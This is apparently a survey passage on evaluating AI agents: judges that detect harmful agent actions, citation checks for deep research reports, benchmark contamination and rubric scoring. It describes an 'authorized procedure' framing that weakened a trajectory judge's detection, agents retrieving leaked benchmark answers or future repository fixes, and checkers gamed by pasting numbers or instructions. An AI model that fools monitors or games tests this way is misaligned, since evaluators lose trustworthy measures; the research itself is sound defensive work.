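Two of the environments came from DecodingTrust-Arena. In the filesystem environment, an agent with a command line stole data, installed keyloggers or damaged files. In the browser environment, it stole passwords and card details or tampered with the user's profile. The researchers confirmed these harms by separately inspecting the system.

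The third environment, OS-Harm, consists of 150 recorded desktop runs that people labelled as safe or unsafe. They cover deliberate misuse, hidden instructions in documents or websites (prompt injection), and mistakes by the agent. No live machine was available, so the state judge inspected recorded screens and the original files. The trajectory judge read the agent's reasoning and a caption of the final screen.

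The trajectory and state judges both gave a verdict on 127 confirmed harms:

| Environment | Harms | Found by both | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

Overall, the state judge found 78% of the harms, the trajectory judge found 60%, and at least one of the two found 86%. The state judge's advantage was largest in the browser, where a recorded click shows much less about its effect than a typed command does.

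On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge found slightly more harms, 41 to 39. This is partly because OS-Harm labels a run unsafe if the agent complies with a harmful request or makes clear progress on it, even if it never finishes. In the eight OS-Harm cases that only the trajectory judge found, the agent had complied but left the system unchanged. One of the two filesystem cases that only the trajectory judge found may be a labelling error, because the suspicious entries were there before the agent started.

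OS-Harm also provides the main evidence on false alarms. Of its 86 harmless runs, the trajectory judge flagged 6 and the state judge flagged 14. Together they flagged 15 different runs. Adding the state judge to the trajectory judge found six more harms but raised nine more false alarms, which is a poor trade if each alarm takes a person an hour to investigate. The labels came from trajectories, so a few of these alarms could be real harms that the labellers could not see. Setia and colleagues suspect that their first version of the judge too readily classifies a disturbed system as damaged.

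In the browser, neither judge raised a false alarm, but the state judge abstained on 26 of the 53 harmless runs.

### Giving one judge both channels

A single judge given all the evidence found fewer harms in every environment than the two separate judges found together. On OS-Harm, it found 42 of 61, compared with 47 for the pair, and it raised 14 false alarms. In the other two environments, the gap was only one or two cases.

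The combined judge also investigated less, making an average of 7.4 calls to gather evidence on the same 150 OS-Harm runs, compared with 18.5 for the state judge. In one case involving a payment card, the state judge found the harm, but the combined judge read the trajectory and reported none. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge stops gathering its own evidence when it has an account of what happened.

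That explanation is plausible, but some of the skipped calls may have been unnecessary. The combined judge found three more harms on OS-Harm than the state judge, with less work. It also found the keylogger and the deleted documents, which the state judge missed. According to the study's abstract, the combined judge misses more harms than the state judge, but the reported counts show this only in the browser, where the combined judge found 20 of 22 harms and the state judge found 21.

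The samples are small. Each environment used one agent model, each DecodingTrust task variant ran once, and the researchers did not rerun the judges to see whether their verdicts were stable. The researchers designed many of the routes themselves, so the 86% figure depends on their mix of tasks. Both judges used the same model, so they may make the same errors.

### How the task's wording affects the trajectory judge

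A trajectory judge reads text that the user and the agent wrote, which can make a harmful action look legitimate. Setia and colleagues tested this with two tasks, one of which was to copy a user's access log into a folder called `stolen_user_data`. They wrote five versions of each task's instruction and ran each version three times. The harmful command was the same in all 30 runs.

When the instruction asked for a short confirmation of compliance, the trajectory judge found the harm in 4 of 6 runs. The researchers then added an introduction saying that the lead security engineer was operating the agent during an authorized procedure. With this introduction, the judge found the harm in only 1 of 6 runs, and its detections on the access-log task fell from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3. Asking the agent for a fuller report without the introduction did not have the same effect.

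The drop is not statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect, gives 0.10 for the access-log task and 0.24 for both tasks together. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, which no result could have reached with three runs on each side. There are 20 ways to place three detections among six runs, and two of them put all three on one side, so the smallest possible value is 2/20, or 0.10. The experiment suggests an effect worth testing with more runs.

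The state judge found the harm in all 30 runs, as expected, since it never read the agent's report. The combined judge also found it in all 30, even though it had the trajectory. This suggests that tools for inspecting the system may protect a judge from persuasive wording, at least on tasks this simple.

The trajectory judge's stated reasons fit the same pattern. In the two DecodingTrust environments, it mentioned that the agent had acted as instructed for 52% of the 31 harms it missed, but for only 1 of the 35 it correctly detected. However, it mentioned an authorized environment about equally often in both groups, and the researchers counted keywords without checking whether these reasons had decided the verdict.

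### Abstaining when evidence is missing

VeriCUA can abstain when its evidence runs out, whereas a checker that must answer yes or no has to guess. It first explores the system and writes a list of requirements, then marks each one as met, unmet or unknown. It cannot mark a requirement as met based on the agent's own statement that it finished. On a live system, marking a requirement as met takes a confirming read of stored data, such as a file or a database entry. VeriCUA needs two separate pieces of evidence against a requirement to mark it as unmet. It passes the run if every mandatory requirement is met, fails it if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains.

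Sun and colleagues compared its verdicts with the official evaluators of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs | Accuracy with abstentions counted as failures | Accuracy of a judge using the last screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 82% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 78.4% |
| OSWorld (desktop apps) | 78% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 70% | 91.6% | 86.4% | 71.6% |

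The accuracy on decided runs is not directly comparable with the last column, because VeriCUA could skip the hardest cases, which the screenshot judge had to decide. Treating abstentions as "fail" verdicts allows a comparison over all runs, but it inflates VeriCUA's accuracy when most runs fail anyway. Agents completed only 23.7% of the ScienceBoard tasks. Judging from the figures, about three-quarters of the ScienceBoard runs on which VeriCUA abstained were failures, so those "fail" verdicts would usually have been correct.

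The official evaluators make mistakes too. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false accepts on OSWorld were successful runs that the official evaluator had wrongly marked as failures.

A checker with better access needs to abstain less often. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could use only the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It falsely accepted 3 of 41 failed runs in both cases.

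A check can also abstain when two judges disagree. If the two separate judges on OS-Harm did this, they would decide 84% of the runs and be wrong on 15% of those. If they instead decided every run, flagging it whenever either judge did, they would be wrong on 20%. But abstaining removes only the errors where the judges disagree, and 14 of the 19 errors that remain are harms that both judges missed.

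### Full, partial and blocked checkers

Abstention concerns a particular run, but a designer can often tell beforehand that a checker will lack evidence. Wang and colleagues divide each task into requirements and look for a part of the system's state that would settle each one. They then grade the checker:

- A full checker covers every requirement.
- A partial checker covers at least one meaningful requirement and lists the gaps.
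- A blocked checker has nothing meaningful to observe, so they don't run the task.

A checker for the expense task that could read the finance folder but not the mailbox would be partial. The designers also forbid weak substitutes, such as taking the fact that a file exists as evidence that its contents are right.

Across 962 tasks, the researchers' checkers covered 92.5% of the requirements. Coverage was lower for some applications that expose less of their state, including the mail program Thunderbird. The researchers kept tasks with partial checkers because removing those tasks would tilt the benchmark towards software that is easy to inspect. But an agent can get full marks from a partial checker while failing a requirement the checker doesn't cover, so anyone reading the score also needs the list of those gaps.

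A checker can cover a requirement and still give the wrong verdict on it. When people reviewed 400 runs by one agent, they agreed with the checkers on 84.0%. The reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 56%. The disagreements came mainly from incomplete state data, requirements the checkers didn't cover, and checks that read the wrong field.

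### Judging the outcome or the path

Researchers disagree about whether a checker should assess how the agent got its result. For recorded runs, Sun and colleagues instruct the model that writes VeriCUA's requirements not to invent rules about the method, because the method doesn't matter if the final state is right. This avoids rejecting an agent that used a keyboard shortcut when the designer expected a menu.

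Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde argue that a good final cart can hide accidental success and unnecessary actions. In their method, the language model that plays the customer also predicts which tool calls the agent should make on each turn. The agent loses points for missing calls and unjustified extra ones, and loses more for an unnecessary change to the cart than for an unnecessary search. Because the predicted calls are a model's guesses, a model judge decides whether an unexpected call was reasonable.

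Much of this dispute goes away if the requirements specify when the path matters. The expense task told the agent to look up exchange rates. An agent that recalled the right rates from memory would leave the same workbook, and only the trajectory, including the log of pages it opened, could show that it skipped the lookup. A ban on sharing customer data also applies to the path, since deleting the copy afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction in a document has failed in a way that matters for the next task, even if it did no damage this time. In each case, the checker only has to test whether a particular event happened, and the agent can choose its other steps freely.

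Checking the path takes preparation as well as computing time. Someone has to record the intermediate states during the run, because they may be impossible to recover later, and the system has to remain available for inspection. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes how the NorthCUA Team, which trains computer-use agents, keeps each workspace open until an evaluator has inspected it and read the execution record. The team selects example runs for training based on both the outcome and the quality of execution. In the later reinforcement learning stage, where the model learns from its own attempts, programs score only the outcomes.

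Checking recorded runs thoroughly is expensive even without a live system. VeriCUA used between 150,000 and 378,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per recorded run, roughly ten times as many as a judge that makes a single call. The state judge in the harm study cost about 4 cents per OS-Harm run with a cheap DeepSeek model and 51 cents with GPT-4.1. At the higher price, checking 10,000 runs would cost about $5,000.

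For this reason, Setia and colleagues suggest running their state judge once over a varied set of tasks, rather than using it for continuous monitoring. That run would find the routes that existing fixed conditions miss, and new conditions could then be written for them. Later runs would need only the fixed conditions, until an agent finds another route.

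## What source checks show about research reports

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. An evaluator can compare the report with its sources, but usually has no program to test or changed system to inspect. The comparison involves several checks, and a citation can pass some and fail others.

### Six questions about a cited claim

Suppose a report claims that new bus lanes cut a city's journey times by 20%, and cites a page on the transport authority's website. Each question about that citation needs a different record:

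| Question | Record that can answer it | What remains open after a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | A request to the address, and a web archive if the request fails | Whether the agent ever saw the page |
| Did the agent open it? | The log of pages the agent's tools fetched | Whether the agent used what it fetched |
| Is the page on the topic? | The page's text | Whether it supports the claim |
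| Does it support the claim? | The relevant passage, as it stood when the agent read it | Whether the passage is true |
| Is the source reliable? | Information about the publisher, and the original data | Whether other sources disagree |
| Did the report leave out contrary evidence? | The full access log, and an independent search | Sources that nobody found |

The authority's page might exist and discuss the bus lanes but give the 20% figure for only one route at rush hour. Even if the page gives 20% for the whole city, the authority may be judging its own project, and the report may omit a university study that found no change.

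Some evaluators deliberately address these questions one at a time. The first layer of the judge in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) passes any claim whose citation exists and is on topic, even if the claim overstates the source. A later layer checks for overstatement, so passing the first layer is not evidence that the source supports the claim.

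### Whether the page exists and the agent opened it

A program can request each cited address and check whether a page loads. If the request fails, the page may have gone offline or the model may have invented the address. To tell these apart, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Across ten models and agents, most of them now superseded, 5% to 18% of cited addresses failed. Between 3% and 13% also had no archived copy, and the researchers counted these as invented.

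The archive is incomplete, so a real page that has gone offline also counts as invented if the archive never copied it. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because the figures exclude addresses that blocked the request, but gaps in the archive push the figures up.

Dead links are easy to fix. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing addresses and let them correct their citations, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each model. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or blocked requests. It also tests only whether a page loads, so an agent that replaces a dead link with a working one improves its score even if the new page doesn't support the claim.

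A working link doesn't show that the agent read the page, because a model can recall an address from its training. The access log can show whether it did. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists every page that the agent's tools retrieved and discards citations to anything else. It also checks claims against the logged text, so later edits and paywalls can't affect the result.

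The log shows that a page was available to the agent, but not that the agent used it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) splits answers into single claims and compares them with the cited pages and the search results. The citation attached to a claim was the most common source of support, at 30% to 46%. Other claims matched a page cited elsewhere in the answer or one that the agent had retrieved but not cited, and some appeared to come from the model's training. Even a match does not prove that the agent used the page, since the model could have learned the same fact in training. A stronger test would be to change the fact on the page, rerun the agent and check whether its answer changes.

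### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often citations that load and are on topic also support the claim. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An agent searches the web and writes a report with inline citations.
2. A fixed program splits the report into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. A citation at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it.
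3. Another program downloads the cited pages.
4. Each pair of a sentence and a page gets three scores of 0 or 1. "Link Works" records whether the page loads. For "Relevant Content", a model judge decides whether the page is on the topic. For "Fact Check", a model judge compares the sentence's facts, numbers and dates with the page.

The researchers ran 14 models on questions drawn from a set of 130. These are some of the results:

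| Model | Links that work | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 frontier models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but those pages supported only 39% to 77% of the models' claims. The three open-source models produced valid citations on only 17% to 40% of the questions.

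Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A true claim with the wrong citation scores 0, and a false claim copied correctly from a mistaken page scores 1. Fact Check gives the same score of 0 when the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge unsure. A support rate of 48% therefore doesn't mean 52% of the claims are false.

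The researchers also varied how many tool calls the agent could make before writing. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of supported claims fell by an average of 42 percentage points between 2 and 150 calls, while working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which the model mixes up facts from too many pages. However, a longer search may also change what the agent writes. A report based on two calls may contain a few general claims, while one based on 150 may contain many specific claims that are harder to support. The paper also gives no counts behind its percentages. A rate of 78.6% could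 come from 11 supported claims out of 14, so the figures for two calls may rest on very few claims.

Scoring each page separately could add to the fall. An example for the citation judge in *Dr.Credit* (2026) is a claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, which cites one source for the date and another for the money. Neither page supports the whole sentence, so a strict judge that sees one page at a time could give both pages 0. *Dr.Credit* also judges the pages together, and gives this claim full marks, or partial marks if only the source for the date is present. If agents cite more pages per sentence after longer searches, scoring pages separately would lower their support rate even if their citations were equally good.

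### How much of the page the judge reads

A judge can also miss support because it sees only part of the page. For the topic judgment, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't say whether the Fact Check judge received the whole page.

The cut probably makes little difference to the topic score, because the start of a page usually shows what it is about. It would matter much more for Fact Check. If the supporting figure were in a table halfway down a long document, the cut would remove it and the judge would score the claim 0.

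Let *t* be the share of claims that the full pages support, and *u* the share of those claims whose support appears only after the cut. A judge that makes no other errors would report *t*(1 − *u*) as the share of supported claims. If the full pages support 80% of claims, and a quarter of those claims have support only after the cut, the judge would report 60%.

Such a cut could also make support appear to fall with more searching, if longer searches lead the agent to longer documents. But it is unlikely to explain the whole fall for GPT-5.4. If the true support rate had stayed at 78.6%, the cut would have to remove about 79% of the supporting passages at 150 calls and none at two calls. Running Fact Check again on complete pages would show how much the cut affected the results, if pages were cut at all.

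### Claims without a citation

If a checker looks only at cited sentences, an agent can easily avoid scrutiny by leaving out citations. But an uncited sentence may still have a source, because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. In *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to recover that source from the surrounding text.

Their system first sorts claims into six types, A to F. Type A claims have their own citations. Type B and C claims have no citation of their own but depend on a cited sentence in the same paragraph or an earlier one. Types D to F are structural statements, the report's own internal statements, and claims with no recoverable source.

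A language model identifies which earlier sentences each sentence depends on. The system then checks each sentence's claim against its own citations and the citations of the sentences it depends on. In one example, a report cites a source for the claim that some solar cells have efficiencies above 45%. The next sentence attributes this efficiency to layering different materials but has no citation, so the system checks it against the same source. The sentence passes only if the system finds support for it there.

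The same example ends with an uncited claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. DEER labels it type F and does not check it against any source, although it may well be the claim a reader most wants checked. Reports without sources still score badly overall. Models without web search scored at most 2.33 out of 10 on DEER's measure of information integrity, compared with 5.9 to 7.0 for deep research systems.

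*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is stricter about missing citations. Its judge gives an uncited sentence a citation recall score of 0 if it decides the sentence is a factual claim that needs a citation. The hurricane claim would get 0, but the sentence about layered materials might too, even though its source is cited in an adjacent sentence.

DEER's recovery method depends on several steps that can fail. In the configuration Han and colleagues chose, the system extracted 90.7% of the claims human experts had identified. Its F1 was 79% for deciding which claims to check and 87% for the final verdict on support. Some claims therefore never reach the verification step, and a report's score does not show which ones.

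### Finding where an error began

A failed citation check doesn't show what went wrong inside the system. Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarises pages, a researcher combines the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Any of them can invent a fact or lose a citation.

Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors in three open-source systems. They start with an unsupported sentence in the final report and compare it with the material the report's writer received. If the material doesn't support the sentence, the writer hallucinated it. If the material supports the sentence but had no citation, or if the writer dropped a needed citation, the writer made a citation error. Otherwise, they move back to the agent that produced the material and repeat the test.

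In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the researcher. The researcher made errors more often, in 70.8% of its sampled sentences versus 30.9% for the orchestrator, but many of the researcher's sentences never reached a final report. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors.

The method works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so it tends to blame the orchestrator. If the researcher invents a note and the orchestrator later drops the citation from it, the method blames only the orchestrator. Fixing the orchestrator might expose the researcher's error. The labels are also uncertain, since the method chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time on 50 sentences.

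The diagnosis still suggested easy changes to try. With one added sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Replacing the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages gave a similar rise.

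### Reliable sources and missing evidence

A cited page can support a claim that is false. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests how agents respond to such pages by presenting the same false value as an anonymous forum post, a trade-publication review or an official audit report. Checking only whether the page supports the claim would pass all three, because each page states the value. One of the study's countermeasures requires the agent to cite at least two independent, detailed records and to follow them when a summary contradicts them.

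An evaluator can also look beyond the cited pages. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks claims that could change the judgment of a report. It starts with the cited pages, runs a limited extra search if needed, and records what it could not resolve. The extra search can uncover contradicting evidence that the report omitted, but only for the claims *CompareDR* selects.

The access log can show when an agent opened contrary evidence and left it out of the report. Identifying sources the agent never found requires another search, because neither the log nor any check of the cited pages can show them.

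Two searches can also give an estimate of how many sources both missed. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) applied the method to medical reviews that try to find every relevant study.

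Suppose an agent finds 40 relevant sources and a librarian finds 30, with 20 in common. The librarian found half of the agent's sources. If she also found half of all relevant sources, there are about 60 in total. Together, they found 50 different sources (40 + 30 − 20), so they both missed about 10.

In general, the estimate is *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*, where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers found by each search and *m* is the number in common. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's formula, a version adjusted for small samples:

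(*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1)(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

For the agent and the librarian, this gives 59.5. The usual standard error is about 5, so the number unseen could plausibly be from 0 to about 20.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that each search finds a given source, and *c* the chance that both do. With *N* relevant sources, the searches find about *aN* and *bN*, with *cN* in common, so the estimate is about *N* × *ab*/*c*. If the searches are independent, *c* equals *ab* and the estimate is about *N*. Searches that use similar words or the same search engine tend to find the same prominent sources, which makes *c* larger than *ab* and the estimate too low. If the librarian had copied the agent's search terms and the overlap had been 25, the estimate would have fallen to 48. The two searches would have found 45 different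 sources between them, so only 3 would have appeared to be missing.

Sources that neither search could reach don't affect the estimate. If another 40 relevant papers were in languages that neither the agent nor the librarian searched, the calculation would still give 60. Two runs of the same agent are therefore a poor choice for this method, because they share a model and a search engine and tend to use similar phrasing.

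More complex models can allow for some dependence, but their estimates can differ. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review of trials on blocked bile-duct stents where one model estimated 82 missing articles and another estimated 127. The method also counts all missing sources equally, although one trial that contradicts the report may matter more than nine that support it.

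### When the search finds the test answers

Access to more sources can also invalidate a score. Developers often publish test questions and answers online, where an agent with web search can find them during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three types of contamination:

- Benchmark metadata leakage means that the search results include addresses associated with a benchmark or a site that hosts exam questions. The agent may not open them.
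- Question-context leakage means that the agent retrieves the question's wording or source passage without the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage means that the agent retrieves both the question and its answer.

Source checks detect metadata leakage by matching addresses, and question leakage by measuring the longest stretch of text that a page shares with the question. A model judge checks for leaked answers. On one benchmark with human labels, it found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

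The agent Tongyi DeepResearch was run on six medical question sets. It retrieved explicit answers for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) in MedMCQA, an older set, but for only 34 of 1,273 (3%) in MedQA and three of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set written by experts.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 points, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 without metadata leakage (20.8%), but the comparison assumes that both sets of questions are equally hard. The three leaked answers can account for at most 2 points, because three questions are only 2% of the 149.

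The same comparison gives the opposite result on two other sets. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 87.3% overall and 90.2% on questions without metadata leakage, which would imply that contamination lowered its score by about 3 points. On MedQA, the difference was 1.5 points in the same direction. A likely reason is that the agent searches longer on hard questions, which gives it more chances to come across a benchmark site.

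Comparing the agent's answers to the same question before and after a leak avoids this problem. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 19% of cases when it retrieved a leaked answer, and in 79% one turn later. Leaked answers clearly influence the agent, but the size of the jump is misleading because a turn without an answer counts as wrong, and the agent might have solved some of these questions anyway. Rerunning each question with the leaked pages blocked would directly measure how much the leaks inflate accuracy.

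A high leakage rate can also inflate scores very little. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so searching, including any leaked answers it found, added only about 2 points. The model's training data may already have covered the material or included the test questions.

Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public datasets. When Scale AI blocked the site, performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST, the US standards institute. It is unclear from NIST's summary whether that drop was measured across a whole benchmark or only on questions whose answers the models had found. If it was measured only on those questions, the overall score would have fallen much less.

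Agents can also find answers without going online. A software repository usually contains its full edit history, and some SWE-bench Verified tasks left later changes accessible. NIST reports that agents searched this history for information about the code's future state, which could include the developers' own fix. An agent that copies this fix can pass every test without showing that it can fix the bug itself. NIST counts such shortcuts and altering the tests as cheating, even if the agent broke no stated rule, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator intended. These shortcuts also put models that stick to the intended task at a disadvantage.

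An evaluator with the complete log can check afterwards whether an agent retrieved leaked solutions. *Agent2World* (2025) checks everything its search agent retrieved for any run of ten tokens that also appears in the reference solutions. It found none, though this test would miss a reworded solution. Many evaluators lack the records needed for such a check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 research systems released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

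Evaluators can prevent leaks more reliably when they control the environment. Before a coding test, they can delete later history from the repository. For research tasks, Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same isolated collection of documents. But the collection has to suit the test. An agent called Valyu, which seems to search a restricted set of sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

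## What scoring rubrics and model judges measure

A research report can cite every claim correctly and still not answer the question, and a spreadsheet can have the right totals in a confusing layout. Evaluators write a rubric for such work because no test or source can settle whether it is good enough. A person or a model judge then decides whether the work meets each criterion.

### From a list of criteria to a score

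Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to build 100 tasks, such as valuing a company or preparing slides for a client. Each task has a rubric that several bankers agreed on, usually with more than 100 criteria. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). A model judge inspects the delivered files and marks each criterion as met or failed.

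The usual score is the share of the total weight that the work has earned:

*S* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of criterion *i*, and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. Any quality that isn't on the list has a weight of zero, so if no criterion covers clarity, a clear report and an unreadable one can get the same score.

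### One wrong payee

Suppose an agent prepares a payment report from an invoice, and the rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, including the amount, the due date and the payee. The agent names the wrong company as the payee but meets the other 19 criteria. The report scores 95%, but anyone who acts on it will pay the wrong company.

The result depends heavily on how the evaluator combines the verdicts:

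| Report | Equal weights | Payee has weight 10, others 1 | Payee required, then equal weights | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the payee is wrong | 95% | 66% | Fail | Fail |
| Only the font is wrong | 95% | 97% | 95% | Fail |
| Six minor items are wrong | 70% | 79% | 70% | Fail |

Giving the payee criterion a larger weight helps, but less so in a longer rubric. If the pass mark is 80% and all other criteria have weight 1, the payee criterion needs a weight of 5 to fail a report on its own in a rubric with 20 criteria. With 100 criteria, it needs a weight of 25, above the maximum of 10 in the bankers' rubrics. Making the payee a required item works for a rubric of any length.

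All-or-nothing scoring passes work only if it meets every criterion, so it is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that the work meets, independently of one another, a perfect report would fail a 20-item rubric 33% of the time (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>) and a 100-item rubric 87% of the time. Averaging the criteria would lower the score by only about two points. All-or-nothing scoring also hides how far an agent got. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to read emails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files, but the grader makes a single comparison with a reference file. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Grades the Graders?* that a leading model scored 0 on this task and two weaker models scored 1. The leading model may have made a real mistake, but the score doesn't show whether it was a small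 one.

Shi and colleagues, who design such checkers at Scale AI, also measured how much averaging can hide a fatal error. They used coding models to write 603 checkers, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. For 38 tasks, they then corrupted the most important number in the finished document. None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted version. Thirteen deducted points for the wrong number, but averaging limited the loss to 0.4–10.7% of the score. The other 25 still gave full marks, so changing the weights wouldn't have lowered their scores.

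They recommend using required items for the core facts and an average for everything else. The average can still be used to compare two imperfect reports or to give partial credit in training, but it shouldn't be read as the share of work that someone could use. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models that Lau and colleagues tested, met a little over half of the criteria, and bankers rated none of its outputs as ready for a client.

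### When a rubric gives credit for bad work

A rubric can give unusable work a high score if it omits a criterion the work would fail. Bankers raised this objection when Lau and colleagues showed them two other benchmarks. In one of them, APEX-Agents, the investment-banking tasks typically have fewer than three criteria. The team reporting the objection was presenting a competing benchmark, but fewer than three criteria can't cover much of a financial model.

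Adding the criterion isn't enough if a surface feature satisfies its wording. Shi and colleagues found checkers that searched for the expected numbers anywhere in a file, so an agent could get full marks for listing the numbers without labels. Other checkers measured overlap with the instructions, which rewarded agents for pasting them into the document. When checkers tested little more than whether a file existed, blank templates and unedited originals could score over 80%.

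In another task, the agent had to clean a dataset and produce a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. Most of the score came from matching reference files, and the same figures earned credit in all three documents. An agent could therefore score well by reproducing the reference values without cleaning any data. Shi and colleagues now recompute the results from what the agent submitted and merge the repeated criteria. Before using a new automated checker, they give it a defective document to see whether the score falls.

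A well-worded criterion still fails if the judge lacks the evidence to apply it. Shi and colleagues gave a model judge a financial memo they knew to be perfect, but the software that prepared the memo for the judge extracted only text and tables, not charts. The memo scored 0.5. The judge marked the criteria about the charts as met, even though it noted that it couldn't verify the data. After the researchers added a model that could read images, the same memo scored 0.98. The judge also caught another agent's chart that showed a loss as a gain.

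Sanayei and colleagues chose the opposite default for Sauron, which marks such criteria as unmet. It also flags the missing evidence and writes a note for a human reviewer.

The evidence a judge needs varies within a single rubric. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) classified 2,464 criteria from 24 of the bankers' tasks. About 21% mainly require the judge to recalculate a figure from its inputs, 16% to inspect the visual presentation, and 9% to trace a value between sheets or files. Extracted text can lose the formulas and layout that these criteria depend on. AutoRubric, a judge that reads the trajectory and can't open the files, came close to the best judge on personal-assistant tasks but fell behind on the banking tasks.

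Sanayei and colleagues tested a version of the same judge on sound runs and on faulty runs where a save command had silently failed to change anything. Even with the full trajectory, the judge flagged the sound runs 20 percentage points more often than the faulty ones. Sauron compared the command with the stored data and separated the two groups perfectly.

### Rubrics written from a code repository

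Experts are expensive, so researchers have also tried having a model write the rubric. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, did this for SWE-bench Verified in three steps:

1. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the issue and explores the repository. It can look at the existing code and tests, but not the hidden tests, the developers' patch or the edit history.
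2. The agent writes about 20 criteria with weights from 1 to 3. They cover the size and location of the edit, the requirements in the issue, the integrity of the code (such as not weakening tests) and the expected behaviour when the code runs.
3. GPT-5 reads the issue, the rubric and a proposed patch, then marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the weighted average, and nobody runs the code.

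To see whether the scores agreed with the hidden tests, the researchers applied the rubrics to patches by a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. Patches that passed the tests typically scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing patches often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. A randomly chosen passing patch scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time (ROC-AUC 0.886). PR-AUC, which averages the share of passing patches among the top-scoring ones as the cut-off moves down, was 0.722, compared with about 0.23 for a random order.

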